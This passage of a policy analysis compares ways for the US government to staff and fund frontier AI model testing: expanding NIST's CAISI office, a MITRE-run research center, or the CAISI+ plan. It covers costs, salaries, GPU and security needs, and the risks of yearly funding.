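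Mingyan Liu's plan for defense research centers assumes 15 to 30 evaluations a year, so 21 to 42 would fall within a 17-month wait. The president's June order on AI gives the government at most 30 days with a covered model before trusted partners receive it. Someone else would have to do the tests in those periods until the center existed.

Speed is therefore a strong reason to use NIST's own testers, the existing defense centers or the NCF contract over the next two years, but a weaker reason not to found a laboratory that might operate for 25 years. Commerce could reasonably start the paperwork for a laboratory while ordering some tests from MITRE, then drop the plan for a laboratory if MITRE's work was good enough.

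### What each plan would cost

CAISI received up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Federal Budget IQ reported that Congress had told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI that year, so CAISI, the government's main tester of frontier models, got less than a fifth of that minimum. NIST awarded MITRE twice CAISI's annual budget for the two AI Economic Security Centers.

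In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. An authorization permits Congress to spend money but doesn't provide any, so CAISI would still depend on the yearly spending bills. Obernolte called the bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, which he then withdrew. He acknowledged that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed.

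The table below compares these figures with the costs of the NCF and the three plans from the Federation of American Scientists. The last column is five times the yearly cost, plus any separate set-up cost.

| Center or plan | Cost to start (millions of dollars) | Yearly cost (millions of dollars) | Five years (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Already open | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
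| CAISI under the House bill | Already open | 20 | 100 |
| NCF, average since 2020 | Already open | 27 | 135 |
| Prototype AI laboratory | No estimate | A few tens, similar to the NCF | About 135 if it matched the NCF |
| Defense research centers as assessors | 30–75 for the whole first year | 20–50 after that | 110–275 |
| Full AI laboratory | No estimate | About 130 if it matched the Software Engineering Institute | 650 |
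| CAISI+ | 155–275 | 67–155 | 490–1,050 |

CAISI+ looks by far the most expensive, but the Federation of American Scientists' memo includes a secure computing facility in its price. Liu's defense centers already have secure buildings, and the laboratory memo doesn't give a price for one. The difference in price therefore isn't good evidence that federal employees cost more than contractors. If the laboratory had to store developers' models, it would need much the same facility as CAISI+, and its costs would rise.

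The plans' yearly costs are closer per person. CAISI+ would cost roughly $840,000 to $1 million a year for each of its 80 to 150 technical staff, and Liu's plan would cost about $530,000 to $860,000 per staff-year of testing. Both figures include computers and other expenses, and neither memo gives enough detail for an exact comparison. An agency choosing between the plans would learn more from what equipment each one needs than from who employs the testers.

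The full laboratory's figure is the least reliable in the table because the memo uses the Software Engineering Institute only as a comparison. The institute's engineers mostly help the Defense Department with software, and a laboratory of the same size that ran large experiments on frontier models could easily spend more.

Each memo also describes a cheaper way to begin. Commerce could open the laboratory as a prototype, and CAISI+ could borrow the Energy Department's computers before it had its own. In a Federation of American Scientists memo, Liu suggests a one-year pilot if the Defense Department can't find the full amount. The department could end the pilot without closing a center or laying off permanent staff.

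Even the cheapest new plan costs more than CAISI does now. Before paying for one, Congress might give CAISI the $20 million in the House bill. If CAISI still couldn't hire enough testers with twice the money, that would be much better evidence for an outside laboratory than its difficulties on $10 million.

### What an outside center could pay

The pay cap for most federal employees is about $197,000 in 2026. Companies pay two to five times the cap or more, by the laboratory memo's estimate, so a new researcher would earn about $400,000 and a senior one $1 million or more, including bonuses and shares.

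The special pay scales that CAISI+ would use for senior specialists and scientists go up to about $228,000, roughly 16 percent above the ordinary cap. That would appeal to someone already in government but would do little to attract someone earning $400,000. Retention bonuses would help a little. The House bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove that cap but withdrew that amendment too.

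An FFRDC's operator sets its employees' salaries. The government limits how much of a contractor employee's pay it will reimburse, but the limit was above $600,000 in 2025. An FFRDC could therefore match AI companies' offers to many new researchers, though not to the most sought-after senior ones.

An FFRDC's freedom to pay high salaries doesn't mean that it has the money to pay them widely. The Software Engineering Institute's budget of about $130 million comes to about $186,000 for each of its roughly 700 staff. That has to cover salaries, benefits, buildings, computers and everything else, so the average salary must be well below the federal cap. Using the institute's 2025 spending of $157 million would raise the figure to only about $224,000. The average includes office staff, and the institute may pay a few experts much more.

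The NCF probably began in the same position. Technical.ly reported that it would employ about 40 information security specialists, and it spent $7.8 million in fiscal year 2015. If it filled all those posts, it spent about $195,000 per specialist, including all its other expenses.

Suppose the prototype AI laboratory had a budget of $27 million and hired 30 researchers. Paying each $400,000 would cost $12 million a year, leaving $15 million for benefits, support staff, computing and the building, which might just be enough. If all 30 were senior researchers earning $1 million each, their salaries alone would exceed the budget. The laboratory could afford a few senior researchers at close to company pay, but most of its staff would have to accept less.

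CAISI's entire $10 million budget would pay 25 people $400,000 each, with nothing left for computers. Even if Congress abolished the federal pay cap, CAISI couldn't afford many people from the leading companies. The laboratory's supporters are right that pay rules make recruitment harder, but the small budget probably matters as much.

An outside center could save some money by sharing researchers with universities. Technical.ly reported that the University System of Maryland would help MITRE operate the NCF. An AI center with a similar partner could hire a professor for two days a week and let them keep a permanent university post. This would work better for research on how to measure a model's abilities than for sudden evaluations, which could come during exam season. The center would also need to be careful about conflicts of interest, because many professors who study AI advise companies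 or receive money from them.

### The computers that testing needs

Testing a model takes far less computing than training one. The laboratory memo says training an industry-scale model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while evaluations and experiments on existing models need millions of dollars' worth of computing a year. A center can buy GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, or rent them from a cloud company.

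For many tests, a center needs few GPUs of its own, because the developer runs the model and the testers send it tasks over a secure connection. The cost depends on how long each task takes. Suppose testers give a model ten attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks, and each attempt uses $50 of computing. One round would cost $50,000, and a center that tested 30 models a year would spend $1.5 million. Repeating the tests with different tools or safeguards would raise this to several million dollars.

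Other tests, such as those that examine what happens inside a model, require the model's weights, so the center has to run the model itself. The CAISI+ memo cites an estimate that a cluster for checking frontier models would need 128 to 512 advanced GPUs. By comparison, Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 GPUs, and xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 when the memo appeared in 2025.

If a GPU cost $3 an hour to rent, 128 of them would cost about $3.4 million a year and 512 would cost about $13.5 million. The smaller cluster would fit the prototype laboratory's budget, but the larger one would cost more than CAISI's entire budget, and half of what the NCF spends. These numbers are more than a year old, and AI agents that work on a task for hours need more computing than models that answer a list of questions. A center should therefore plan for the upper half of the range, or rent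 extra capacity as needed.

MITRE already has a cluster of about the right size. Its Federal AI Sandbox, announced in 2024 with 256 Nvidia GPUs, gives federal agencies computing for AI projects. Staff from MITRE's AI laboratory could also help run experiments there. This is an advantage over a new operator, which would have to order equipment and hire people to maintain it. But other agencies use the Sandbox too, so NIST would need guaranteed access to enough GPUs on short notice.

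Security would be harder to arrange than computing power. The CAISI+ memo proposes that its isolated cluster meet Security Level 5, the highest level in the research organization RAND's standards for protecting model weights. It cites a warning from the consulting firm Gladstone AI that no existing data center or AI company is secure enough. If that is still true, neither MITRE nor the government could safely put a developer's most valuable model in an existing data center.

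The memo suggests using the secure facility only for the most sensitive work, such as tests that involve weapons secrets, and running the rest on other computers. This is a sensible way to limit the expense. Most tests could run on the developer's own machines, which would avoid creating another place from which someone could steal the model. But the testers would then depend on the developer's equipment and might not be able to confirm that they were testing the version customers would get.

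Under the memo's schedule, construction of the secure facility would begin 12 to 18 months after the program started. An outside laboratory that needed such a facility would have the same wait, possibly in addition to the time it took to choose an operator. Commerce could save more than a year by starting to design the building before choosing the operator.

### Long contracts and yearly money

MITRE's contract can last 25 years, but NIST pays for the work mainly out of money that Congress provides one year at a time. About three quarters of the contract money that HigherGov traces to a particular account came from NIST's yearly appropriation for research. As of March 2025, MITRE could receive up to $43 million more from its existing orders, but about $39 million of that depended on options that NIST could decline.

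As a result, the NCF's spending has varied a good deal, falling by almost a third from 2021 to 2023 while the contract remained in force. A security project can often wait until the next budget, but an AI center that lost a third of its testers might take years to replace them, since they could quickly find other jobs.

In April 2025 MITRE nearly lost funding for a much better-known program, the CVE list of software flaws that it maintains for CISA. On April 15, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the program's board that its contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract at the last moment, for 11 months. Some board members promptly announced a nonprofit foundation so that the list would no longer depend on a single government sponsor.

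The funding scare is a serious warning for supporters of an outside AI center. The program was 25 years old, had few critics and cost very little by federal standards, yet its sponsor, CISA, left the decision on extending its funding to the last day. Despite its long experience of running research centers, MITRE could not make CISA pay. An AI center that had just embarrassed a powerful developer would have more enemies and might not get a last-minute extension.

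MITRE benefited from having more than one contract. In September 2025, CISA used NIST's contract to buy a year of support for the list. An AI center could survive the loss of one customer if several agencies used it. But the main sponsor would have to provide enough money to keep the staff together, because other agencies are unlikely to pay for testers who are between projects.

Federal testers don't lose their jobs just because a purchase order expires, which gives a government office a small advantage. Even so, NIST had lost more than 700 employees by early 2026, and Congress decides the office's funding every year. The House bill would authorize CAISI's funding for six years, slightly longer than the five-year agreements FFRDCs work under, but a future Congress could still provide less than the authorized amount.

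The administration has requested $729.2 million for NIST's laboratory programs in 2027, down from $843.9 million in 2026, and a House bill would provide slightly less. NIST (2026) nevertheless plans to spend $17 million more on AI, partly to expand CAISI's work. So an AI order might be safer than most of NIST's other contract work for now, although the administration's enthusiasm for AI may not extend to testing it.

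NIST could protect an outside center against some of this uncertainty by paying for a testing order in full at the start, as it did with the one-year order for the infrastructure center. If the rules on its funds allowed it, a two-year order would be better. Researchers would know they had work for two years, and MITRE could rent computers for longer at a lower price. NIST would have less freedom to change its mind, so it should first ask MITRE to complete a small trial evaluation. It should also decide whether to renew the order at least six months before the money runs out, so that the testers don't have to start looking for other jobs while still examining a model.
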